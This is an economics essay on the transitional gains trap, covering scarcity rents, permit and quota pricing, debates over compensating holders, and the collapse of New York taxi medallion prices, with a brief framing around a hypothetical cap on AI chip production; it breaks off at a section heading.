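# The transitional gains trap and the difficulty of lifting a cap on AI chips

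## Scarcity rent and how it enters the price of an asset

The transitional gains trap is an argument about why governments find it hard to lift a limit on supply, even one that no longer makes anybody in the industry better off. Gordon Tullock named it in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). Taxi permits are the usual illustration. A New York medallion, the permit that allows a cab to pick up passengers from the street, costs almost nothing to print, but once sold for about a million dollars, not including a car. Buyers paid that much because the number of cabs was fixed, and keeping other drivers out brought extra income to those who held a permit.

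A cap is a legal limit on how much of a good producers may make, or on how many units may be in use. A quota is one holder's share of that total, which the holder can often sell or lease. When a cap restricts supply, the good sells for more than it costs to supply, and newcomers cannot enter and bring the price down. That difference is the scarcity rent, the yearly income a holder earns only because of the cap. Pasour (2005), in *The Tobacco-Quota Buyout*, gives an example from American tobacco, whose production the federal government controlled from the 1930s until 2004. If the supported price is $2 a pound and growing a pound costs $1.50, the right to sell that pound is worth 50 cents a year.

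A right that brings in 50 cents every year is worth several dollars today, and competing buyers will bid its price up towards that sum. Expected scarcity rents thus become part of the asset's present price, a process economists call capitalization. The people who hold the asset when the government introduces or tightens the cap make a one-time profit, the transitional gain. Later buyers pay for the rents in advance through the higher price. *Causes and Consequences of Capitalization in Canadian Agriculture* (2005) describes a long-standing concern that capitalization enriches farmers on their way out and may "impose a heavy tax on those entering".

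A cap on AI chip production would legally limit how many processors for training and running large AI models manufacturers could make in a given period, and permits would divide that total among them. The trap matters because these permits could earn a scarcity rent too, and owners who had paid for them would have reason to defend the cap even after it was no longer needed for safety.

### The price of a permanent right

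Take a right that pays a rent of R dollars at the end of each year for as long as the cap lasts. A buyer could earn a yearly return of r on the same money elsewhere; this is the discount rate. The buyer also sees a chance, h, that the government will end the cap in any given year without compensation. Call h the abolition risk. The payment due in year t is then worth R(1 − h)^(t−1) / (1 + r)^t today, since the cap must survive t − 1 earlier years and the money arrives t years from now. Adding up all the years gives a short formula for the price V:

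V = R / (r + h)

Abolition risk therefore lowers the price just as a higher interest rate would.

Suppose a taxi permit earns $40,000 a year in scarcity rent and the discount rate, r, is 5%. If buyers think the cap is permanent, they put the yearly chance of abolition, h, at zero, and the permit costs $40,000 / 0.05, or $800,000. If they put h at 5%, it costs $40,000 / (0.05 + 0.05), or $400,000.

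A driver who was already working when the cap began and received the permit free is $400,000 richer at the lower of these prices. Selling the permit turns the whole gain into cash at once. The late buyer pays $400,000 and collects $40,000 a year, a 10% return. Half of that return makes up for the one-in-twenty chance each year of losing the permit's whole value, so on average the buyer earns the same 5% as on any other investment. With no abolition risk, the buyer pays $800,000 and earns 5%, so the cap doesn't make the late buyer better off in either case.

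If the city abolishes the cap without compensation, every permit falls from $400,000 to zero. Original holders who never sold go back to an ordinary driver's income, but they paid nothing for the permit and keep the rents they have already collected. Those who sold lose nothing. A late buyer who paid $400,000 three years ago has received only $120,000. To recover the purchase price with 5% annual interest, that buyer needed fifteen yearly payments, and with a 5% risk of abolition each year, the odds of receiving the fifteenth were slightly worse than even.

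Buyers who thought abolition least likely lose the most from it, because they paid the most. If buyers expect a 5% abolition risk when the cap begins and gradually come to expect none, the permit doubles in price with no change in the rent. Whoever holds it during those years makes a second windfall, and the next buyer has twice as much to lose. Expected compensation also raises the price. Because h covers only abolition without payment, a buyer who felt certain of full compensation would pay $800,000 however likely abolition was.

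The price of a farm quota can overstate what a farmer would lose if quotas were abolished. Van Kooten (2019), in *Reforming Canada's Dairy Sector*, points out that the rent on a milk quota is the gap between the capped market's price and the cost of producing one more litre. Restricting output keeps that cost below the price that would prevail with open entry. A farmer who keeps producing after abolition therefore loses less on each litre than the full quota rent. The taxi example avoids this problem by assuming that a driver's costs are the same with and without the cap.

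### Growing rents and rights that expire

Rents rarely stay level. If buyers expect them to grow at a rate g each year, the price becomes approximately R / (r + h − g), provided r + h is larger than g. A holder's total rent can grow even when the rent per unit does not. Barichello (1984), in *Analyzing an Agricultural Marketing Quota*, noted that Canadian dairy marketing boards often gave existing holders free extra quota when demand rose, and that a holder gains as much from 1% more quota as from a 1% rise in its price.

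A right that lasts N years is worth less than a permanent one. Its price is the permanent price multiplied by 1 − ((1 − h) / (1 + r))^N. The results below use the same $40,000 permit and 5% discount rate.

| Type of right | No abolition risk | 5% abolition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, level rent | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Permanent, rent growing 2% a year | $1,333,000 | $500,000 |
| Ten years, level rent | $309,000 | $253,000 |

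Modest growth adds two-thirds to the price of a permit that buyers consider safe, but only a quarter to the price of one they consider risky. With no abolition risk, the ten-year permit is worth about $173,000 when it has five years left and nothing on its last day, so its expiry costs the holder nothing. This holds only if buyers believe the permit will end on schedule. If they expect the government to renew it, they will pay for the renewal as well, and a refusal to renew will hurt them much as abolition would.

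### Abolition risk in quota prices

Where people can both lease and buy a quota in an open market, economists can use the formula to estimate the risk of abolition that buyers expected. The lease price is the yearly rent R, the sale price is V, and the ratio R/V should equal r + h − g. Subtracting a reasonable interest rate r from R/V and adding expected growth g gives an estimate of h, the abolition risk.

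The early evidence comes from American tobacco allotments, which gave growers permission to grow tobacco on a set acreage. Growers could at first sell an allotment only together with the farm, so *Capitalized Values of Tobacco Allotments and the Rate of Return* (Seagraves, 1969) used regression analysis to separate the allotment's value from the land's. In 1944–46, when the programme had just become effective, a year's earnings from an allotment were about 75% of its price. By 1957–62 they were 16%. Seagraves attributed the fall to a dramatic rise in investors' confidence, which is the second windfall described above.

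Barichello found similar returns in British Columbia's milk quotas. Farmers there rarely leased quota, so nobody could observe the rent directly. But between 1971 and early 1975 they could sell unlimited extra milk at a lower price, and the gap between the two prices measured the rent. It averaged 32% of the quota's price. With a real discount rate of 8% and expected growth of 3.2%, Barichello put the yearly risk of abolition at 20%. Other plausible values for the two rates gave risks between 18% and 22.5%. The same prices also fit a buyer who expected no abolition but insisted on getting the money back in 3.6 years. The estimate depends more on the assumed timing of abolition than on plausible changes in the two rates. Barichello's formula puts the current year's rent at risk too, and the simpler assumption used for the taxi permit gives 27% from the same inputs.

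The Ontario quota exchange allowed a more direct check. In 1980 farmers could buy industrial milk quota with the current year's allowance either unused or already filled by the seller. The only difference between the two was one year's right to produce, so the gap in price was one year's rent. It averaged 10.25 cents a litre, on quota that sold for about 36 cents. After a small tax adjustment, the rent was 29% of the price, from which Barichello derived an abolition risk of 18%.

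High returns on quota might have a cause other than fear of abolition. Farmers usually had to be active producers to own quota, and most of their wealth was already in their farms, so they would demand a higher return if quota did badly whenever farming did. Sumner and Wilson (2005) tested this in *Capitalization of Farm Policy Benefits and the Rate of Return*, using monthly data on California dairy quota from 1970 to 1998. Quota returned about 27% a year, and its monthly return was double that of a broad index of American shares. Yet its returns had almost no connection with the stock market and, if anything, tended to move against the profit margin on milk. Owning quota therefore made a dairy farmer's finances steadier, which should have lowered the return. Sumner and Wilson consider fear of a policy change the plausible explanation, although their test only rules out the other one. Wilson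 and Sumner (2004) provide more direct support in *Explaining Variations in the Price of Dairy Quota*, where they found that the return on the same quota rose in periods of policy uncertainty.

American law allows the government to revoke a fishing quota at any time without compensating the holder. New Zealand grants its quotas in perpetuity and compensates holders if it discontinues a programme. Grainger and Costello (2011), in *The Value of Secure Property Rights*, compared lease and sale prices in both countries and in Canada, where quota is also a revocable privilege. After controlling for interest rates, species and the state of the fish stocks, they found that the ratio of lease price to sale price was nearly 14 percentage points higher in the United States than in New Zealand, and about 7 points higher in Canada. They calculated that a ratio of 15% with a discount rate of 5% implies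 an 11% yearly chance of revocation. The ratio was lower where the legal right was stronger, although the American figures cover only four fisheries and the Canadian result weakens under some specifications.

Fishing quota prices in New Zealand behaved much as the formula predicts for a secure right. Newell, Papps and Sanchirico (2007), in *Asset Pricing in Created Markets*, studied 15 years of trades and found that quota sold for about ten times its yearly lease price. The ratio of lease price to sale price fell from 13% to 7% as real interest rates fell from 10% to about 4%, and it averaged only two or three percentage points above the risk-free rate.

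Canadian milk quota has moved from one pattern towards the other. Van Kooten cites discount rates of 20% to 49% among dairy farmers in the early 1990s, and a sharp rise in quota values after the Uruguay Round of world trade talks ended in 1994 with the quota system still in place. In Ontario, the inflation-adjusted price of a unit of quota, roughly one cow's output, rose from about $15,000 in the mid-1990s to more than $30,000 in 2004. The farmers' marketing board blamed speculation. Meilke and Cairns (2011), in *An Evaluation of Milk Quota Exchange Policies*, disagreed because, even at $30,000, plausible rents implied a discount rate of 8.6% to 10.4%, which does not suggest a bubble. They attributed the rise to lower interest rates, easier credit and a lower risk of policy change. Economists have not settled the question, and Meilke himself co-wrote a 2009 article that, in van Kooten's summary,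 called the rise a bubble.

The most recent estimates are the lowest. Barichello (2022), in *Pulling Back the Veil*, put the abolition risk in Canadian milk quota at about 20% in the 1980s and 15% in 1998–2009, and in Alberta at 7% in 2021 and 3% in 2022. The 2022 figure looks too low. Barichello's own inputs for that year are a lease price of $7.05 and a sale price of about $149 per kilogram of butterfat, interest of 2.45% and expected growth of 5.47%. These imply a risk of about 7%; subtracting interest from growth and leaving out the rent gives 3%. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that growth exceeds interest forever, and with no growth the estimate falls to about 2%. On any of these figures, Alberta's farmers feared abolition far less than British Columbia's did in the 1970s. Between 2009 and 2022 the real lease price of Alberta quota fell by about 5% a year while its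 sale price rose by about 1% a year, and by November 2022 the right to sell the milk of one more average cow cost a farmer roughly 44,000 Canadian dollars.

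## Tullock's argument, premise by premise

In the 1930s the US government allowed lemon growers to run a marketing board, a legal cartel that held back part of each year's crop to keep the price up. The economist Robert Higgs uses the lemon board to explain why government privileges often outlast their purpose in the Independent Institute's *Gordon Tullock and the Transitional Gains Trap*. The price of lemon land included the scarcity rent, as the price of a taxi permit does, so growers who bought land later had reason to defend the cartel long after the Depression.

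Spelled out in full, the argument has seven steps:

1. A cap on supply creates a scarcity rent.
2. Buyers expect the rent to continue, so they bid it into the price of the permit, quota or land that carries it.
3. Holders retire, die or sell, until most of the people who hold the asset have paid for the rent.
4. Ending the cap would cost these people much of their capital.
5. Holders are few and well organized, while those who would gain from open entry are many and would each gain little.
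6. The people who would gain cannot arrange to compensate the holders.
7. The cap therefore stays, even though its holders now earn no more than they would elsewhere.

In Tullock's summary of the economic steps, quoted by Moorhouse (1984) in *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws*, the successors of the first beneficiaries rarely make exceptional profits, but they "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift". The point about small, organized groups comes from Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that a few people with a lot at stake organize more easily than a crowd whose members each have little at stake. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, reads the 1975 article as resting on the step about compensation. On this reading, the trap exists because nobody can strike a deal over the rents that all parties would trust.

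In 1975, Tullock wrote that governments are stuck with their predecessors' mistakes, but advised them to "try to avoid getting into this kind of trap in the future". AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023) compares this passage with Adam Smith's view of tariffs. Smith also warned against creating new monopolies, but thought that governments could dismantle old ones if they did it slowly and gave long warning.

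Tullock's later work was less gloomy. In *Achieving Deregulation* (1978), he told reformers that they would probably do better to forget past monopoly profits and buy the holders off. He added that governments could occasionally impose heavy losses without compensation, as owners of American oil and gas wells had recently found. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986), he noted that nineteenth-century England had deliberately dismantled an elaborate system of privileges, and argued that few research topics mattered more than how its reformers had won political support. John Kay was more pessimistic in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004), calling the harm from restrictive licensing "irreversible". The English case is hard to square with that claim, and Tullock's argument holds up better as an account of why the trap is difficult, rather than impossible, to leave.

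### Caps that leave little rent to defend

Some restrictions leave their holders with little to lose if they are lifted. Tullock's example in 1978 was American air travel, where regulators had limited competition and kept fares high. Airlines could not undercut one another, so they competed by improving their service, which cost more than passengers thought it was worth. Much of the extra money passengers paid covered these costs instead of reaching the owners. Tullock therefore expected deregulation to hurt few people, and noted that airline profits had risen to extraordinary levels in 1978 as the government eased its controls. A saleable output quota leaves less room for such waste, because a producer who wants a bigger share of the market has to buy it from someone else.

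The first holders may also have spent much of their gain on getting the cap adopted. Tullock thought that lobbying and similar costs tended to use up the transitional gain, leaving even the original holders no better off. The later steps of the argument still hold, because past spending on lobbying does not change the price at which a permit sells.

### What late buyers paid for

The late buyer in the taxi example paid half price because of the risk of abolition, and if the city abolishes the cap, that buyer has lost a bet. Louis Kaplow, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the general argument against compensating people in this position. His *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) argues that uncertainty about government policy is much like any other business uncertainty, and that markets usually handle it more efficiently than government relief does.

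*Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) illustrates this with a flood plain. Owners who bear their own flood losses build less where floods are more likely. If the government pays for the damage, owners keep the profits from dry years without bearing the flood losses, so they build too much. Compensating people for a change in the law has the same effect, because it lets them ignore the chance that the law will change.

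Kaplow also rejects the argument that buyers deserve compensation because they relied on the law as it stood. Whether people can reasonably expect compensation depends on whether governments usually provide it, so their expectations cannot settle what the policy should be. Kaplow adds that gains and losses from legal change call for much the same treatment. By the same logic, a government that compensates holders when a cap ends would also tax the windfall when the cap begins. Slides from NYU Law attribute a similar complaint to the tax scholar Michael Graetz, that it is lopsided to let people keep the gain when a tax break is introduced and then spare them the loss when it is repealed.

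This case is narrower than it can sound. Kaplow conceded in 2003 that some of the 1986 wording was partly due to "excessive exuberance or carelessness". The main analysis assumes that the reform is a good one, that everybody knows the compensation policy in advance, and that the only market failure is that people take less care once they are insured. Kaplow treats investors' poor information as a separate complication.

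Poor information matters a good deal, because a buyer who overlooks a 5% risk of abolition pays the full $800,000, and the seller keeps the discount that would have compensated the buyer for that risk.

But the Canadian evidence suggests an error in the opposite direction. If British Columbia's milk quota had faced Barichello's 20% risk of abolition every year from 1975 to 2022, its odds of surviving would have been about one in 36,000. It survived, and farmers who bought early and held on earned far more than a normal return, so Tullock's claim that successors make no exceptional profits fails for them. One surviving programme cannot establish a general bias, and farmers may have wanted their money back quickly. But Kaplow's argument fits those cautious early buyers much better than it fits the Albertans who bought in 2022, when the price included little discount for the risk of abolition.

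Other critics would protect even some investors who judged the risk correctly. Fisch, whose view Kaplow discusses, would protect people who relied on long-settled law that seemed very unlikely to change. Kaplow answers that such laws are hard to identify, and that the chance of change always rises before a reform passes. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* argues that for certain kinds of tax change, the efficient policy is to guarantee that existing investments keep their old treatment.

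The flood comparison also has a weakness. Unlike a flood, abolition is a political decision that permit holders can lobby against, and every holder who stands to lose $400,000 has reason to. Kaplow's argument is about what a government should pay, and it gives holders no reason to accept losing the whole purchase price. It does imply that they have less to defend in markets where buyers feared abolition and so paid less for their permits.

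### Why it should matter that holders have paid

Turnover among permit holders is central to Tullock's argument. If one permit in twenty, chosen at random, changes hands each year, half of the original holders are gone after about fourteen years and nearly four-fifths after thirty. In the comments on Henderson (2018), a reader raised an objection with the economist David Henderson, using the example of a government rule that fuel makers must use ethanol, which raises the value of cornfields. The reader asked why someone who has just bought a cornfield would fight harder for the rule than someone who owned it from the start. Both would lose the same market value if the rule ended, and what either of them once paid is a sunk cost.

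Henderson accepted the logic but doubted that most people think this way. He argued that people who received a privilege for free feel some guilt about it, that reformers feel little guilt about taking it from them, and that people defend a windfall less fiercely than money they have earned. The reader replied that researchers had failed to replicate many of the psychological experiments behind such claims. Tullock apparently relied partly on psychology too, since Coate and Morris, whose model is discussed below, cite his 1975 discussion of taxi licences for the idea that people resist a loss more strongly than they pursue an equal gain.

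Turnover leaves the sum at stake unchanged, but late holders differ from early ones in two other ways that do not depend on psychology. First, late buyers often borrow. The economist Eric Crampton pointed out in Offsetting Behaviour's *No transitional gains traps* (2012) that some would go bankrupt if the cap ended, and that their banks were also counting on the rents. Second, late buyers have a stronger case to put to voters, because abolition would spare the sellers who made the windfall and punish the buyers. Gary Galles concludes from this in the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* that there is "no fair way out".

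In *Policy Persistence* (1995), Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris show how a policy can increase the stake itself. Their model has one firm, one politician and two periods. Some made-up numbers illustrate the mechanism. The firm earns $10 million a period in an ordinary business. In a second business it earns $14 million if a government policy protects it and $5 million if not. Moving between the two costs $2 million each time, and the protection costs the public $10 million a period. The politician cares about national wealth and contributions, and will sacrifice $2 of national wealth for $1 in contributions.

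Suppose the second period begins with the firm still in the ordinary business. Protection would raise its income by $4 million, but moving into the protected business would cost $2 million, so the firm will pay at most $2 million to get the policy. The policy would reduce national wealth by $8 million, so the politician wants at least $4 million, and the two can't make a deal.

Now suppose an earlier government introduced the policy in the first period and the firm moved. The firm will make $14 million if the policy continues, but only $8 million if it ends, because the firm would have to move back. It will therefore pay up to $6 million to keep the policy. Continuing the policy now reduces national wealth by only $4 million, partly because ending it would cause another costly move. The politician will accept $2 million, so the policy continues, even though the firm could not have paid enough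 to have it introduced.

In general, having already moved raises the firm's willingness to pay by twice the cost of moving. If moving is free, the effect disappears. The result also requires that only the firm can lobby, because an organized public would outbid it.

Buying a permit, unlike moving a business, does not make the cap more valuable to the permit's holder, because the buyer's $400,000 goes to the seller and builds nothing. Coate and Morris explain why caps persist when they lead people to build barns or factories they would not otherwise have built, and they predict that policies will last longer where such investment is larger. If a cap has produced only a market in permits, their model gives no reason for it to persist, so the explanation has to rest on debt, sympathy and the dislike of losses.

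Persistence can also do harm before a policy begins. In the published version of *Policy persistence*, Coate and Morris (1999) show how voters who expect a policy to stay may reject it even if it would be useful for a time.

### Paying holders to leave

Tullock's 1978 article includes a simple proof that the people who gain from ending a cap could afford to compensate those who lose. Suppose the city in the taxi example has 10,000 permits and each cab gives 10,000 rides a year. A ride costs $10 to supply but sells for $14, so each permit earns $40,000 a year and together they earn $400 million. With open entry, suppose the fare falls to $10 and the number of rides rises from 100 million to 140 million. Passengers save $400 million a year on existing rides, which is exactly what the permit holders lose. If demand falls in a straight line as the fare rises, the 40 million new rides are worth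 $80 million more to passengers than they pay, and that is the net gain.

This surplus makes the survival of caps puzzling. Gary Becker and Donald Wittman argued in the 1980s that political competition should remove such waste. Becker's argument relied on rival interest groups, and Wittman's on politicians who show voters a better deal. George Stigler instead denied, as Boudreaux recounts, that American sugar subsidies were inefficient, since nobody could remove them without cost while sugar farmers remained a powerful lobby. Almost any lasting policy is efficient by that definition, so the definition does not help explain why some caps end and others stay.

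Part of the answer is that the surplus is hard to collect. Suppose the city tries to replace the whole $400 million a year by charging the same tax on every ride. In this example, each dollar of tax reduces the number of rides by 10 million, so a tax of t dollars raises t × (140 − 10t) million dollars. The lowest tax that raises $400 million is $4. That returns the fare to $14 and the number of rides to 100 million, so passengers gain nothing. Tullock observed that full compensation might mean charging each consumer a different price, based on how much that person valued the extra service.

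Holders may settle for less if the price of a permit already reflects their fears. At $400,000 each, 10,000 permits cost $4 billion, and interest at 5% is $200 million a year. A tax of about $1.61 a ride would cover that interest, and passengers would pay $11.61 instead of $14. But once holders expect a buyout at the market price, the price of a permit rises towards $800,000, the yearly interest doubles to $400 million, and the tax returns to $4. A government that wants a cheap buyout therefore has to set the payment before holders expect one.

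Compensating holders is easier when part of the markup covers waste. Tullock believed that regulation nearly always raised producers' costs. If half of the $4 markup covers needless expense, holders have only half as much rent to lose. Crampton argued that Canada could abolish its milk quotas and dairy tariffs together and compensate quota holders with government bonds. Under Crampton's proposal, a temporary tax on dairy products would pay off the bonds, and consumers would still pay slightly less than before.

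Munger thinks the deeper obstacle is trust. His main example is a corrupt official who sells permissions. A reformer might promise to replace the lost bribes every year, but the official knows that the payments can stop once he no longer has the power to demand bribes. Munger concludes that Becker and Wittman both assume a reliable promise that governments cannot make. His argument is persuasive for illegal income, which nobody can openly compensate, and for any promise to pay later. It is much weaker for a legal quota, because a government can hand over cash or tradable bonds on the day the quota ends. The United States bought out its tobacco quotas in 2004, so it is not generally true that nobody can arrange compensation.

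Taxpayers also have reason to distrust a buyout. Crampton thought the best objection to a dairy buyout was that the government might pay off the farmers and then support them again a few years later. Holders can't always turn to the courts, either. Suska (2016) argues in *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing* that American medallion owners have no plausible constitutional claim to compensation when new competitors enter, which leaves compensation to politics.

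A government could instead announce that the cap will end in ten years. Permits would still sell, as leases do, although Kay doubted the plan would work and asked who would want to buy an asset certain to lose value. If buyers felt sure of the ten years, the ten-year permit priced earlier would sell for $309,000. Holders would take their loss on the day of the announcement. A permit that buyers had thought permanent would drop from $800,000 to $309,000. One that already sold for $400,000 because buyers feared abolition would drop by only $91,000, since its holder would exchange an uncertain right for a shorter but secure one. Smith's long warning therefore costs holders least where they were already worried, provided they believe the promise.

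### Officials and voters who prefer the cap

Tullock regarded the creation of transitional gains as a mistake, but Randall Holcombe thinks it may serve a purpose. His *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (2019) combines the trap with Fred McChesney's theory of rent extraction, in which politicians collect payments by threatening to take something away. Owners of valuable permits make good targets. A bill that raised this year's chance of abolition by 25 percentage points would cost the holder of a $400,000 permit about $100,000 in expected value. Ten thousand such holders would together be willing to spend up to $1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying to defeat it.

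Late buyers will pay less for a permit if they can foresee the threats. If holders must spend $8,000 a year to keep politicians friendly, the net rent is $32,000, and at a 5% abolition risk the permit sells for $320,000 instead of $400,000. The loss then falls on whoever held the permit when the practice began, and later buyers lose more only if a threat is new or larger than they expected. Holcombe's account would explain why politicians might keep talking about abolition for decades and never vote for it. Quota prices that imply a high risk of abolition are consistent with his account, but they would also be consistent with sincere reformers who kept losing.

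Officials can be holders themselves. Munger cites reporting from India that a junior engineer's post at a development authority cost a bribe of 10 million rupees. The buyer expects to recover the money from contractors, so an honest reform would wipe out the investment, much as deregulation wipes out the value of a taxi medallion. Such officials gain from making approvals slower and harder, because they can then charge more for speeding them up.

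Britain's experience shows that reformers can avoid this kind of opposition. In the early nineteenth century, Parliament abolished a number of sinecures, which were paid government posts with little or no work, but let each holder keep the post for life. According to Tullock, the reform took years to save money but met no political opposition. This method would suit a permit that its owner can sell or bequeath less well, because the permit doesn't end when the owner dies.

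Crampton suspects that the real support for some caps comes from the public. In Offsetting Behaviour's *Transitional gains trap* (2010), he suggested that Canadian voters like the idea of small dairy farms supplying their milk and don't worry much about the inefficiency. Taxing the winners and buying out the losers seemed so easy to him that he could not see what would stop it if people really wanted it. He also observed that when the public is ready for change, compensating the losers barely seems to matter.

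Two years later, Crampton gave more weight to public confusion. Readers of a newspaper article that proposed a dairy tax and a buyout saw the word "tax" and concluded that milk would become more expensive, although the plan would have made it cheaper. Martha Hall Findlay, a Canadian politician who favoured such a plan, had argued that dairy farmers were too few to swing an election. Crampton worried that they could still pay for advertisements that made everyone else afraid of imported milk.

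Both explanations are a commentator's guesses, not survey results, and they call for different remedies. Voters who want small farms might accept open entry together with a direct payment to small farms. Voters who misunderstand the tax need a clearer explanation, or a buyout that doesn't rely on a new tax at the checkout. Tullock had described the same confusion when a programme begins. He argued that open cash transfers to a well-organized group are too blatant to pass in a democracy, so politicians choose complicated schemes that hide who pays. Under a cap, consumers pay through the price of milk or a taxi ride, where the transfer is hard to see. A buyout appears in the public accounts, so it looks more expensive than the cap it replaces.

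### How the trap differs from its neighbours

Economists often discuss the trap together with rent seeking, the effort and money that people spend to obtain privileges from government. Tullock was a founder of both ideas. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* gives the example of an industry that pays to obtain a tariff, and this spending adds to the tariff's cost. But the trap can arise without rent seeking, as Tullock's analysis of Alaska's oil money shows, since nobody had to lobby for the oil. The state had far more revenue than it needed and first considered distributing the surplus as cash. Tullock reasoned that, because any American may move to Alaska, people would have arrived to share the money until lower wages and higher housing costs made the move no longer worthwhile. Only early residents and property owners would have gained. The gain would still have been transitional, and anyone who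 bought a house at the higher price would have lost when the payments ended.

Olson's theory explains which groups win favours, but Coate and Morris note that it does not explain why a favour is harder to remove than to refuse. Under his theory, farmers organized well enough to keep a subsidy were presumably organized well enough to obtain it, so its earlier introduction makes no difference. In Tullock's argument the earlier introduction does matter, because a cap creates owners who have paid for it. For example, Galles points out that the American tax deduction for state property taxes raises house prices, so people who bought later have paid for it and would lose from its repeal. These homeowners number in the tens of millions, so they are not the small, concentrated group that Olson describes.

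Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik offered a third explanation in 1991, based on uncertainty about who will gain. Suppose 100 voters are deciding on a trade reform. Forty-five know that they will each gain $10. The other 55 work in protected industries. Ten of them will find better jobs and gain $10 each, and 45 will lose $5 each, but none of them can tell which group they will be in. Each of the 55 therefore expects to lose about $2.27, so they vote the reform down, even though 55 of the 100 voters would have gained. None of them has bought anything, and there is no capitalized rent to protect. If a government pushed the reform through anyway, the new majority of winners would vote to keep it.

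Taxi permits don't involve this uncertainty, because every holder knows that abolition means losing $400,000 and passengers know that fares will fall. The passengers would easily win a simple vote, so the holders have to rely on lobbying or public sympathy. If the cap were abolished, the holders would still want it back.

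## Taxi medallions and what holders lost when entry opened

New York has never repealed its cap on yellow cabs, yet its medallions have lost about 90% of their peak value. Ride-hailing cars, which the cap did not cover, took much of the cabs' business. Tullock's argument is about whether a government will lift a cap, but holders can lose the scarcity rent while the cap stays in force.

*Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs, 2022) traces the cap to the Depression, when unlicensed drivers undercut the taxi companies and many cab drivers went on strike. In 1937 the city made it illegal to run a taxi without a medallion and sold about 12,000 of them for $10 each. Owners could resell them, and the city issued no new ones for almost sixty years. From 1979 owners could also lease out their cabs by the day. By the end of the century fewer than 30% of cab drivers owned a medallion.

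Brian Rosenthal investigated the medallion market for The New York Times in 2019, and The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted the articles in *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times*. The prices below up to 2018 come from Rosenthal and Jacobs. The 2021 price comes from *NYC Yellow Taxi Medallion Crisis, Explained* (Khafagy, 2021), and the latest comes from *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026).

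| Date | Approximate price of a medallion |
|---|---|
| 1937 | $10 |
| 1950 | $5,000 |
| 1985 | $100,000 |
| 1997 | $200,000 |
| 2006 | $500,000 |
| 2014 | over $1,000,000 |
| April 2015 | $600,000 |
| 2018 | $160,000 |
| September 2021 | $80,000 |
| October 2026 | $100,000 |

### Cars outside the cap

Only medallion cabs could pick up passengers who hailed them from the street. Other hired cars had to be booked, and the city did not limit their number. The lack of a limit mattered little while passengers had to book by phone and wait. Uber arrived in 2011, and its app made booking a car almost as quick as hailing a cab. In January 2015 the Taxi and Limousine Commission, the city's taxi regulator, issued rules that treated app requests differently from street hails. Jacobs considers the distinction artificial, since an app car in Manhattan usually arrives in under three minutes.

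The number of app cars and other hired cars rose from 40,000 in 2010 to more than 120,000 in 2019, according to Khafagy, while the city held yellow cabs at about 13,500. Yellow cab rides fell from nearly 500,000 a day at the start of 2012 to around 350,000 four years later. The City Council rejected a cap on app cars in 2015 and adopted one in 2018, after medallions had lost most of their value.

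The price formula shows why medallion prices could fall so far before the cabs' income did. If buyers of the $800,000 permit priced earlier start to expect its rent to shrink by 10% a year, even without expecting repeal, g becomes −10% and the price drops to about $267,000 before the owner has lost any income.

### How much of the peak was credit

Medallion prices climbed to $1 million as lenders loosened their terms, a rise that app cars don't explain. Rosenthal built a database of every sale since 1995 and found that the price rose fivefold between 2002 and 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders had once required a large down payment and full repayment within five to ten years, but by 2013 many buyers put down nothing. Some loans ran for fifty years, and others required only interest payments, indefinitely. Evgeny Freidman, one of the largest fleet owners, said in a 2012 speech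 that he deliberately overpaid at city auctions to raise the value of the medallions he already owned.

The city also sold medallions, holding 16 auctions between 2004 and 2014. Under Mayors Bloomberg and de Blasio, it made more than $855 million from medallion sales and taxes on private trades. It advertised medallions as "better than the stock market" and overstated their average prices by 13% on its website. At one auction of permits for wheelchair-accessible cabs, a pair sold for almost twice the top bid of 2008, according to ABC11's *2 New York City taxi medallions fetch $2.5 million at auction*. By auctioning new permits at the full market price, New York took part of the transitional gain, which gave it a reason to want that price high. Gary Roth, a city analyst, warned in an internal report that a fall in prices could leave recent buyers owing more than their medallions were worth,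 but his superiors did not act on it.

Rosenthal's figures allow a rough check on the $1 million price. Buyers at the peak typically earned about $5,000 a month before loan payments, or $60,000 a year. Mohammed Hoque, a driver whom Rosenthal interviewed, agreed to pay $1 million for a medallion in 2014, three years after Uber arrived. He made about $30,000 that year and could expect $6,400 a month as an owner, or about $77,000 a year. Compared with his $30,000, owning a medallion added between $30,000 and $47,000 a year. At a 5% discount rate, with no growth and no risk of new competition, that extra income was worth $600,000 to $940,000, which is less than the price he agreed to pay.

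The baseline is only one driver's pay, but by this estimate New York medallions returned 3% to 5% a year, often less than the interest on the owner's loan. Ontario's milk quotas, by contrast, still returned at least 8.6% a year at $30,000 a unit. At the 2002 medallion price of $200,000, the same income would have been a return of 15% to 23%. Lower interest rates account for part of the change, and David Yassky, who ran the commission from 2010, suggested that medallions might have been undervalued for decades. But many owners could keep up their payments only by borrowing more as prices rose, and a fixed income could not have supported that for long.

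Rosenthal also points out that revenue per cab fell only about 10% after Uber's arrival, while medallions lost 90% of their value. This is weaker evidence of a bubble than it seems, because a medallion's price depends on the rent, which is what remains of revenue after costs. Suppose a cab brings in $150,000 a year and costs $110,000 to run, including normal pay for its drivers. If revenue falls by 10% and costs stay the same, the rent drops from $40,000 to $25,000. If buyers also begin to see a 15% risk each year of losing the remaining rent, the medallion's price falls from $800,000 to $125,000, even with no misconduct by lenders.

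The market might have collapsed even without app cars, as nearly all the industry veterans Rosenthal interviewed thought, but it probably would not have fallen this far. If easy credit had been the only problem, prices should have settled near their level before the lending boom. Instead, medallions now sell for about half of what they cost in 2002, before adjusting for inflation. In Chicago, where New York investors used similar methods, the price rose from under $50,000 in 2006 to nearly $400,000, then fell to $30,000 or less by 2019. Philadelphia medallions peaked at $550,000, and the Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in September 2025* lists five sales at $15,000 each. Credit explains much of why prices rose so high, but lost rent better explains why they ended below where they began.

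### What debt did to the losses

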